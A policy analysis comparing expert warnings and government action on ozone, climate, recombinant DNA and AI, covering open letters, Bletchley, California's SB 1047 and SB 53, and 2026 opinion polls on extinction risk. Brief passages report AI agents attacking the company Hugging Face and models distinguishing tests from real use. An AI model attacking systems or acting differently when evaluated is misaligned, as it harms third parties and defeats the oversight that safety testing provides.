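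Companies that stood to lose from climate policy only had to make people think scientists were still arguing about climate change, not prove that the climate was safe. As Cook and colleagues describe, the Western Fuels Association, a US coal group, spent $510,000 on a 1991 campaign to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". The campaign used dissenting scientists as spokesmen to create the impression of an active debate. Journalists who gave both sides equal space then helped make a small minority of scientists seem like half the field.

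DuPont had also stressed uncertainty in the 1970s, but the uncertainty was real then. The Academy's estimates of ozone loss later fell from 16% to 2–4%, and DuPont helped pay for academic research that could have proved it wrong. Asking for more evidence is misleading when the evidence already exists and the people asking would oppose action whatever it showed.

Cook told Scientific American, in *How to Determine the Scientific Consensus on Global Warming*, that public ignorance of the consensus is "delaying climate action", and he planned publicity for his study to correct that ignorance. The experiments on petitions and false balance described earlier make it plausible that organised doubt weakened public support, but they don't show how many laws it stopped. A US campaign also can't explain slow progress in countries it never reached. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation either, because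 many governments did little even after approving the IPCC's summaries line by line.

The other explanation is cost. In 1997, Maxwell and Briscoe warned that the ozone treaty was a poor precedent for climate policy, because the costs of preventing climate change would fall heavily on a few industries while the benefits would be spread widely. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated CFC production, and they could sell the replacement, whereas a coal company cannot easily become a solar manufacturer. Oil-exporting countries have a veto over the wording of IPCC summaries. Today's voters would also have to pay for benefits that mostly go to other countries and later generations, so even those who accept the science may prefer to wait.

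Falling prices have since changed some decisions without changing anyone's beliefs. The IPCC's 2022 report on reducing emissions found that the unit cost of solar power fell by 85% and that of wind power by 55% between 2010 and 2019. Texas produces more wind power than any other US state, though its leaders have mostly opposed climate policy. A landowner or power company there can profit from a turbine without holding any view on the climate.

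But governments helped bring the prices down. Germany and other countries subsidised solar panels when they were still expensive, partly because of concern about the climate, and manufacturers learned to make them more cheaply as sales grew. China's support for its manufacturers had other motives too, such as exports. So persuading a few governments early may have made it unnecessary to persuade many others later. Cheap electricity does little, though, to reduce emissions from cattle or cement, where the cleaner option often still costs more.

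### Scientists who restrained themselves

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1973, scientists at a conference worried that bacteria carrying such DNA might spread disease, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the danger. The Academy set up a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, which met in April 1974 and published an open letter that July.

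The letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new combinations of antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of US biology, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

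There was no consensus that the experiments were dangerous. The 11 signatories wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", since hardly any data existed. Many scientists protested, but every laboratory observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with some lawyers and journalists. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the meeting as contentious and gruelling. The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments estimated to be more dangerous. The NIH issued guidelines along these lines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

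The letter had to persuade the experts themselves, who would give up little by complying. It named specific experiments, and researchers expected a decision within a year. No industry depended on the technique yet. Herbert Boyer, who signed the letter and was one of the technique's inventors, co-founded Genentech, the first company built on it, only in 1976. A scientist who ignored the moratorium would also have had trouble publishing the results unnoticed.

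Self-interest is a rival explanation, because scientists who regulate themselves may avoid stricter rules from outside. This fits the 1975 Asilomar meeting better than the 1974 letter. The letter's signatories risked inviting regulation by drawing public attention to a danger that few politicians had heard of. After the letter was published, however, participants at Asilomar had good reason to show that they could manage the risk. Congress considered bills to regulate the research in 1977 but passed none.

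Critics say the scientists kept the public out of a decision that affected everyone. The letter called for a meeting of "involved scientists", and the organisers left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The narrow agenda and technical audience did make it possible to agree within days, but people living near the laboratories, who might have been harmed by an accident, had no vote.

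Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, weaken the argument that outsiders would have got in the way. In 1976, the city council stopped the riskier experiments at local universities and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. After hearing evidence for months, the panel recommended letting the research continue with extra safeguards, and the city agreed. This is only one case, but the residents reached much the same conclusion as the scientists.

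### What the comparison can and cannot prove

| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate change, since 1990 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Models warned against further growth; cause of the hole disputed | Very high that humans cause warming | Low on the size of the danger |
| Cost of action | Moderate, with substitutes about five years away | High, though falling for electricity | Months of delay for some experiments |
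| Opponents | A few producers, the largest of which changed sides | Large industries and fossil-fuel exporters | Individual scientists |
| Visibility of harm | A "hole" over Antarctica | Gradual, and hard to see in any one event | None; entirely hypothetical |
| Result | Binding cuts | Treaties, but rising emissions | Complete voluntary compliance |

Recombinant DNA is a clear counterexample to the claim that expert consensus is necessary for action, and the ozone treaty is a partial one. Climate change counts against the claim that consensus is sufficient. In these cases, action that required little sacrifice and faced weak opposition went further than action backed by strong scientific agreement. Visible harm helped the ozone treaty but can't be essential, since recombinant DNA had harmed nobody.

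A weaker claim, that consensus makes action more likely, is consistent with all three cases. Suppose consensus raises the chance of a strong treaty from 20% to 40%. Most cases of consensus would still produce no strong treaty, and some strong treaties would be made without consensus. To detect the difference, researchers would need dozens of comparable cases, including forgotten ones. People remember Asilomar because the moratorium held, and few histories record the calls for restraint that scientists ignored. The three cases also can't show whether cost or opposition mattered more, because the two in which governments or scientists acted quickly had both lower costs and weaker opposition than climate change.

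These histories mostly predate modern AI and compare their cases with other dangers. Maxwell and Briscoe compare ozone with climate change and toxic pesticides, while Time's *Doomsday* likened the 1974 moratorium to physicists' 1939 appeal to colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that Germany could use. AI researchers and campaigners later adopted the recombinant DNA precedent. In 2017, the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar and called the resulting list of commitments the Asilomar AI Principles.

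The parallel is weakest on who controls the work. Berg and his colleagues could keep their promise by not running their own experiments. An employee of an AI company who signs a call for a slowdown usually can't stop a training run, and the executives who can would give up revenue, which the biologists of 1974 did not have.

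## Open letters, expert reports and the AI decisions that followed

Campaigners often credit the expert warnings issued since 2023 with later government decisions. This section rates each such claim as documented if the record shows that officials relied on the statement, plausible if the timing fits but other explanations do too, and unsupported if there is no such evidence or officials made the decision before the statement was published.

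### What the two 2023 statements asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the pause did not cover AI research in general or products already on the market. The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May and now lists 31,810. Elon Musk signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

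No leading laboratory announced a pause. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter. So although OpenAI briefly appeared to comply, the claim that the letter slowed training is unsupported.

The letter also listed seven measures that policymakers and developers should put in place, including regulators for AI, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks, audits and liability for harm. Governments have since introduced several of them in some form, but with a list this long, some were likely to be adopted even without the letter. If each measure had an independent 30% chance of being adopted without it, the chance of at least one being adopted would be 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%.

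The extinction statement of 30 May asked for much less, only that the risk get the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war, and its signatories were more prominent. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leaders from Meta. The center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact.

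One stated aim of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that others know it, and so on. A minister who privately worries about extinction may say nothing for fear of ridicule. Once she knows that her colleagues have also seen Hinton's name on the statement, she can raise the subject more safely. The statement could change what officials say without changing how dangerous they think AI is.

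### The road to Bletchley Park

The UK held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 17 April | Members of the European Parliament call for a global AI summit |
| 24 May | Sunak discusses "existential threats" with the heads of three AI companies |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement |
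| 7 June | The UK announces its summit |
| 26 October | Sunak quotes the extinction statement and announces an AI Safety Institute |
| 1–2 November | Governments, companies and researchers meet at Bletchley Park |

The clearest official response to the pause letter came from twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were negotiating the EU's AI Act. They disagreed with some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. They also asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and US President Joe Biden to convene a summit. Agence Europe (2023) dates this request to 17 April. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* reported that Biden's press secretary, when asked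 about the letter, did not say whether the administration would urge Congress to regulate AI.

The twelve mention the letter, which documents that it prompted them to respond. The AI Act includes duties for general-purpose models, and the letter may have strengthened them. But EU member states had already put provisions on general-purpose AI into their version of the law in December 2022. The twelve also wrote that the recent spread of powerful AI had made them reconsider their work, so they might have promised new rules even without the letter.

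In Britain, the evidence on the extinction statement's influence is stronger but less straightforward. The UK Government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) referred to the experts' warning of the week before. But a week is a short time to plan an international summit, and TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) suggests that Sunak had planned it before the warning. Two people with knowledge of his May meeting with the three company heads told TIME that he invited them to the summit there and asked why they had signed a declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

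The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates that meeting to 24 May, six days before the statement appeared. Sunak may have heard about the statement privately while the center was collecting signatures, or TIME's sources may have merged two conversations. The pause letter can't be the declaration they meant, because it made no such comparison and none of the three had signed it. If Sunak did issue invitations on 24 May, the statement's publication cannot have caused the decision to hold a summit, though advance knowledge of it could have.

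In October, Sunak (2023) quoted the statement in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* and said that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, noted that some experts think it will never happen, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". This did not contradict the statement, because its signatories had not asked for a law.

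Sunak had other reasons to host a summit. In the press release announcing it, his government presented Britain as able to move faster outside the EU and welcomed the US company Palantir's choice of Britain for its European AI headquarters. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, the Institute for Government, a British think tank, said he was in his element when talking about technology. G7 leaders had also agreed in May to cooperate on AI.

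Advice given less publicly influenced the details. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a US think tank, says its staff worked with the UK behind the scenes, arguing for an international panel of experts, helping to sketch an AI institute, and arguing that developers should test advanced models before release. Sunak proposed all three. This is Carnegie's own account, and other advisers may have suggested the same things, but it fits Haas's theory better than the open letters do.

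The extinction statement is documented to have given Sunak a public justification. It plausibly made extreme risks more prominent at the summit, but the claim that it caused the summit is unsupported.

Participants at the Bletchley summit also discussed a pause. The roundtable summaries in the UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) say that a pause in some aspects of frontier development might be suitable. They also say that current models pose no existential risk and that researchers disagree about future ones. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the summit's declaration, which acknowledged a potential for catastrophic harm but did not commit them to a pause.

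AI companies had promised Sunak's government "early or priority access" to their models, but TIME reports that nobody had agreed on what this meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained system and are a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, and the officials settled for testing through a chat interface. By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, some before release. TIME found that the institute often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell whether the tests had made any model safer.

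### Whose interests the letters served

Critics almost immediately accused the signatories of self-interest, suspecting hype or, as with Yandle's bootleggers, a wish for rules that would hurt competitors. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Reuters noted in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the Future of Life Institute. Musk had also incorporated an AI company, xAI, earlier that March, so a pause by OpenAI would have helped him catch up.

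These facts show motive, but most of the scientists who signed did not run AI companies. Hinton had just left Google, partly so that he could speak freely. The companies' later behaviour also does not fit well with the idea that they wanted regulation to protect them from competitors. In 2024, OpenAI and Google opposed California's proposed binding rules for the largest models, although their leaders had signed the extinction statement. Their opposition fits better with the charge that signing was easy publicity, or with a sincere worry that did not extend to rules the companies disliked.

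Other critics objected that the pause letter drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models, as evidence. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". In a statement published by the AI research institute DAIR, she and her co-authors blamed the harms on the people and companies that deploy AI, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative working conditions.

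The letter's opening questions included propaganda and lost jobs, and its demands for audits and liability overlap with theirs. Not everyone who signed was mainly worried about extinction. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) interviewed early signatories for *Why They're Worried*, a student paper that was not peer reviewed, and found a range of concerns. Readers can easily assume that every signatory shared the letter's most dramatic fear.

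Hoes and Gilardi tested whether such warnings distract readers, but not whether they distract institutions. The Institute for Government (2023) reported criticism of the Bletchley summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Sunak promised that the new AI Safety Institute would examine everything from bias to extreme risks, but in February 2025 the next government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Ministers justified this narrower focus by national security, not by the threat of extinction. Evidence that warnings displaced other concerns is harder to find in the EU, whose AI Act regulates both discrimination and general-purpose models.

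### Two Californian bills, one year apart

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, sponsored two bills on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
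| Safety plan | Write one, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Publish one and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Allowed, with a public report |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down fully | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No requirement |
| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
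| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

Experts split publicly over SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio and Russell urged California to adopt it. Three equally famous researchers, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Andrew Ng and Meta's Yann LeCun, opposed it, arguing among other things that it would discourage developers from releasing models openly. OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

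Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The same day, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop safeguards. Li, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, then led a working group that published a draft report in March 2025 and a final version in June. The final report recommended transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and outside risk assessments, but did not support or oppose any particular bill.

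Wiener introduced SB 53 in January as a short bill on whistleblowers and public computing. In July, after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The law's preamble cites the working group, so the report's influence on the law is documented.

It is less clear that expert agreement explains why Newsom signed. Hinton and Li had not resolved their dispute about whether developers should be liable for catastrophes. The working group answered an easier question, which its members might have agreed on even in 2024. Newsom had also chosen the group's members, including a prominent opponent of the bill he had just vetoed, so their agreement is weak evidence of agreement across the field. Still, it made his decision easier to defend, because an opponent of SB 1047 could hardly call SB 53 the work of alarmists when Li had co-written the report behind it.

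SB 53's narrower content is a better explanation for why Newsom signed it after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 never forbids a release, and by 2025 the largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so it mostly required them to keep doing what they said they did. Newsom's veto message had objected to SB 1047's focus on size, but SB 53 focuses on size at least as much, because it has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most duties for the richest companies. Either this objection was not decisive, or Newsom thought that a crude threshold mattered less when the duties were light.

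Industry opposition also weakened. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, and Meta and OpenAI fought it less hard than its predecessor, though trade groups still objected. This was probably mainly because the bill was narrower, since Anthropic's endorsement came two months after Wiener's July rewrite. An earlier version of SB 53 also required outside audits, which the working group had discussed favourably and industry disliked, but the legislature removed that requirement before the final vote.

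National politics also changed. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a Democratic governor had more reason to act alone under President Trump than under Biden. With only two bills to compare and at least four differences between them, nobody can tell how much each difference affected the outcome. Most plausibly, light duties made the law acceptable to both Newsom and the companies, and the report supplied both those duties and a respectable source for them. This fits the advocacy coalition framework, since opponents conceded only details.

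### A report without recommendations

Sunak's proposal for an expert panel, modelled on the IPCC, led to the International AI Safety Report. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. A group of researchers drafts the text, and representatives of some 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD comment on it. Governments can object to a sentence but, unlike in the IPCC, cannot veto it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025, two short updates late that year, and the second edition in February 2026.

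Where researchers disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes their positions without taking a vote or counting how many hold each one. On loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, the first edition says that some experts find it implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This reflects the disagreement more honestly than a single percentage would, but a reader cannot tell whether a given camp contains half the field or a handful of people.

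The report makes no policy recommendations because its mandate is to summarise the science, leaving governments to weigh safety against other goals. This also makes it easier for countries that want very different laws to take part. It gives the report some protection against the obvious criticism that, in Pielke's terms, an issue advocate is leading the work of an honest broker. Bengio, the chair, signed both 2023 statements and campaigned for SB 1047. His co-authors and the country panel can check his judgement, though he and the writers have the final say over the content.

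The report describes a problem policymakers face, which it calls the evidence dilemma, but doesn't advise them on what to do. Policymakers who act early may impose useless or harmful rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The second edition keeps this framing and focuses on risks from the most capable systems. It notes that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety plans in 2025, but that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

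Governments have mainly used the report as background for summits. The interim version came out before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish safety plans. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already published such plans in 2023, so the claim that the report produced the promise is unsupported. The first full edition came out less than two weeks before the Paris summit of February 2025. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the meeting "pivoted to boosterism" and revealed deep fractures between governments. The United States and Britain refused to sign even the summit's mild closing statement. Governments thus showed less caution when the report was longer and better reviewed, which is strong evidence that assessment reports are not enough to move them.

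The second edition came out before another summit, in New Delhi, and the United States declined to back the report. The report's clearest influence on a law, California's SB 53, came only through a working group of experts whom the governor had appointed. The group cited the first edition and adopted its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole, which is conceptual use in Weiss's sense.

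### Calls for red lines and a prohibition

Two collective statements in 2025 asked for more than either of the 2023 ones. In September, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for, and on how to enforce those limits. It gave examples, such as AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the final list to governments.

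Two days later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. The UN opened a Global Dialogue on AI Governance that week, but the General Assembly had voted to create it in August, before the call, so there is no basis for crediting the call with the dialogue. By early October 2026, governments had not agreed on any such red lines.

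The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published the following month, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatures soon after the launch, and the institute's page later showed 134,015. CyberScoop listed Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, among the signatories. The coalition was broader than in 2023, but anyone could sign, so the total mostly measures how far the appeal spread.

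Most campaigns cite consensus as a reason to act, but this statement makes it a condition for lifting the ban. The ban would therefore stay if experts remained as divided as the sceptics and the concerned group in FRI's project. Supporters think this is the right burden of proof for an irreversible step. Opponents can reply that a few dissenters could block a beneficial technology for ever, especially as the statement doesn't define "broad" or who counts as a scientist.

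The bill by Sanders and Casar contains a similar demand. The statement may have encouraged them, but the similarity isn't evidence of where they got the idea, and Sanders had warned about AI's effects on workers for other reasons. No country has enacted the prohibition.

### Persuasion in private

Campaigners can also talk to legislators directly instead of issuing public statements. Between September and December 2023, US Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" for senators. Musk, Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the first, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. Schumer said that when he asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. A later session covered doomsday scenarios.

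In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published a policy roadmap that recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI research and development and asked committees to consider many kinds of rules. The link between the forums and the roadmap is documented, because the senators presented the roadmap as a result of the forums. But they left the hard choices to committees, and Congress passed no general AI law.

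Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that secrecy contributed to the failure. Without public hearings, they say, neither the press nor voters understood the proposals or the need to act, and bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and personal data stalled despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the format in a letter in June 2023, so they are defending their own prediction. Their explanation is plausible, but Congress has held public hearings on privacy for years without passing a general privacy law. The forums do show that even months of access to experts is not enough to get legislation passed.

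ControlAI's briefings of British parliamentarians are closer to a sustained attempt at persuasion. Its staff meet members one at a time, explain the risk of extinction and ask them to sign a public statement supporting binding rules for the most powerful AI systems. By its own count, ControlAI had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 had signed by December. Anyone can check the signatures on the public list of supporters, but ControlAI is the only source for the number of meetings, what members believed beforehand and what changed their minds.

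The two Houses of Parliament have nearly 1,500 members, and the list also includes some from the devolved legislatures, so fewer than 7% of Westminster members had signed. ControlAI can choose whom to approach, and members decide whether to accept a meeting, so the signatories were probably more sympathetic than average from the start. Some already had a position. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, which is close to what ControlAI asks supporters to endorse.

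Over 100 parliamentarians took a public position after ControlAI began asking them to, and many plausibly would not have done so unprompted. There is no evidence yet that this changed government policy. When the number passed 100, ministers still had not introduced the bill their manifesto had promised. ControlAI could learn more about its effect by listing the members it hopes to meet, inviting a random half first, and comparing the two halves' speeches, written questions and votes a year later.

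## Polls and votes before and after the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to prepare for a possible slowdown. In September, two researchers at one of those companies warned the public in much starker terms. Pollsters were already tracking what Americans thought of AI, and a national election followed within two months. This timing makes 2026 an unusually good year for studying whether expert warnings influence the public and Congress. The warnings' effect is still hard to isolate, because AI agents had just attacked a real company, data centres had become a local political issue, and the parties were fighting for control of Congress.

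### From the employees' letter to the election

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models; six House members propose mandatory security audits |
| 28 July | 1,134 employees of AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
| September | Hinton, Bengio and other researchers publish a joint paper |
| Week of 7 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic and warns of extinction; Evan Hubinger, who works there, agrees |
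| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower development |
| 14 September | President Trump writes of a "sick conspiracy" against AI |
| 16 September | Ten House members ask congressional leaders for urgent legislation |
| 29 September | Senate talks are at a standstill; Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both chambers of Congress |

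The signatories of the July letter asked Washington to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Employees who sign with their employer's approval risk little, so their signatures are weaker evidence of alarm than a resignation.

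The September warnings were blunter. The Indian Express reports Coxon's claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. Hubinger said Coxon was right and put the risk above 10% within the next decade. Coxon's claim was a kind of consensus message, since it told the public what insiders believed, but he gave no number and cited no survey of them. Hinton and Bengio had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so their joint paper probably surprised politicians less than a resignation did.

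Some members of Congress reacted within days. Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator, said Washington needed to wake up, and Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican representative, asked for a special session on AI. Trump said he worried about losing to China, not about extinction. He wrote in posts that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). According to Common Dreams, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was less qualified than the people developing AI to write the rules. Yet many of those people had just asked the government for help, and OpenAI was calling for mandatory national requirements.

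### Opinion had soured before the warnings

Polls can show that the warnings changed opinion only if a pollster asked the same question before and after them and the answers differ by more than sampling error. In a poll of 1,000 people where half give a certain answer, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.58 percentage points. For the difference between two such polls, it is √2 times as large, or 2.24 points. The usual 95% threshold is 1.96 times that, or about 4.4 points. Smaller differences could easily be chance, and pollsters' weighting usually raises the threshold a little.

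Quinnipiac University has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The table combines results from Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the September release, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

| Date of release | More good | More harm |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 38% | 44% |
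| March 2026 | 34% | 55% |
| September 2026 | 34% | 53% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026, then fell by two points by September, after a summer of incidents and warnings. The March poll had 1,397 respondents. If the September poll was about as large, chance could explain a change of up to 3.7 points, including this fall, but a true rise of more than about two points is unlikely.

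Quinnipiac's question is about daily life, so someone could become terrified of extinction in the 2030s and still expect AI to help with her tax return this year. The results count against a general worsening of opinion about AI after the warnings, but they can't rule out a rise in the specific fear that Coxon and Hubinger described.

Other long-running polls confirm that opinion of AI began to sour before the September warnings, but they end too early to show whether the warnings had any effect. Gallup (2026) found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, only back to about its 2023 level of 40%. The latest Pew Research Center poll, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), dates from late June. It found that concern about AI in daily life had grown over the years, and that worry about lost jobs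 was growing too.

YouGov has asked more than once how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that April, 12 days after the date of the pause letter. In November, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, YouGov found 43% among 1,989 adults. With samples of these sizes, a change must exceed about 2.3 points to be distinguishable from sampling error, so concern probably fell slightly. This counts against the idea that the statement alarmed the public, although the statement may have prevented a larger fall, or the pause letter may have briefly raised the April figure.

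By September 2026, the answers had split along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% among liberals, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. With only 300 liberals in each poll, a change would need to be about eight points to exceed sampling error, so the 19-point rise is real. Because the polls are three years apart, they cannot show how much of the rise came before the July attack and how much followed it or the September warnings.

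### Why the extinction figures differ so much

In 2026, several pollsters asked about extinction, and their results range from 17% to 73%. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an online magazine. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) covers a poll of 2,064 adults that Public First, a London research firm, ran for Politico in the week after Coxon's resignation. The YouGov figure below comes from YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

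| Poll in 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, September | AI is almost certain to destroy humanity | 17% |
| The Argument, May–June | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Public First, September | Destruction is almost certain or a significant risk | 37% |
| YouGov, March | Very or somewhat concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% |
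| Public First, September | There is at least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |

The 27% in June and the 73% in September are answers to different questions, so the difference between them is not evidence that fear nearly tripled. The Argument asked whether extinction was likely, while Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can reasonably be very concerned, because extinction would be so terrible. Quinnipiac also asked about something that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is much easier to accept than a claim that AI will end it.

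The three Public First figures come from a single question, and each depends on where the reader sets the cutoff. Politicians who want to play down the fear can cite the 17%, while campaigners can cite the 63%. The answers are also imprecise, since "moderate" could mean 5% to one respondent and 40% to another.

People also readily say a disaster is likely when a pollster asks about it. In one YouGov survey, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 70% thought the same of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion. Such answers may reflect general unease more than considered forecasts.

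Giving respondents the option to say they are unsure also changes results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% were not sure. Excluding the unsure respondents would raise the "too quickly" share to 63/84, or 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% for a similar question in May, when nearly everyone chose one of the three speeds. So Pew may have found slightly more worry than YouGov among people with an opinion, despite its lower headline figure.

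The same problem affects polls about policy. When Public First asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll from the same month, also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. These polls show clear support for caution, but much less for the prohibition some campaigners want.

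In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Few respondents would personally notice slower development, and the question did not mention higher prices or the risk of losing ground to China. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), when Public First raised international competition, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not give way to other countries on AI, even if keeping its lead meant taking risks.

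### Fear that few people rank first

In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2% both thought it likely and named AI. Most of the 6% therefore had other reasons for caring about AI.

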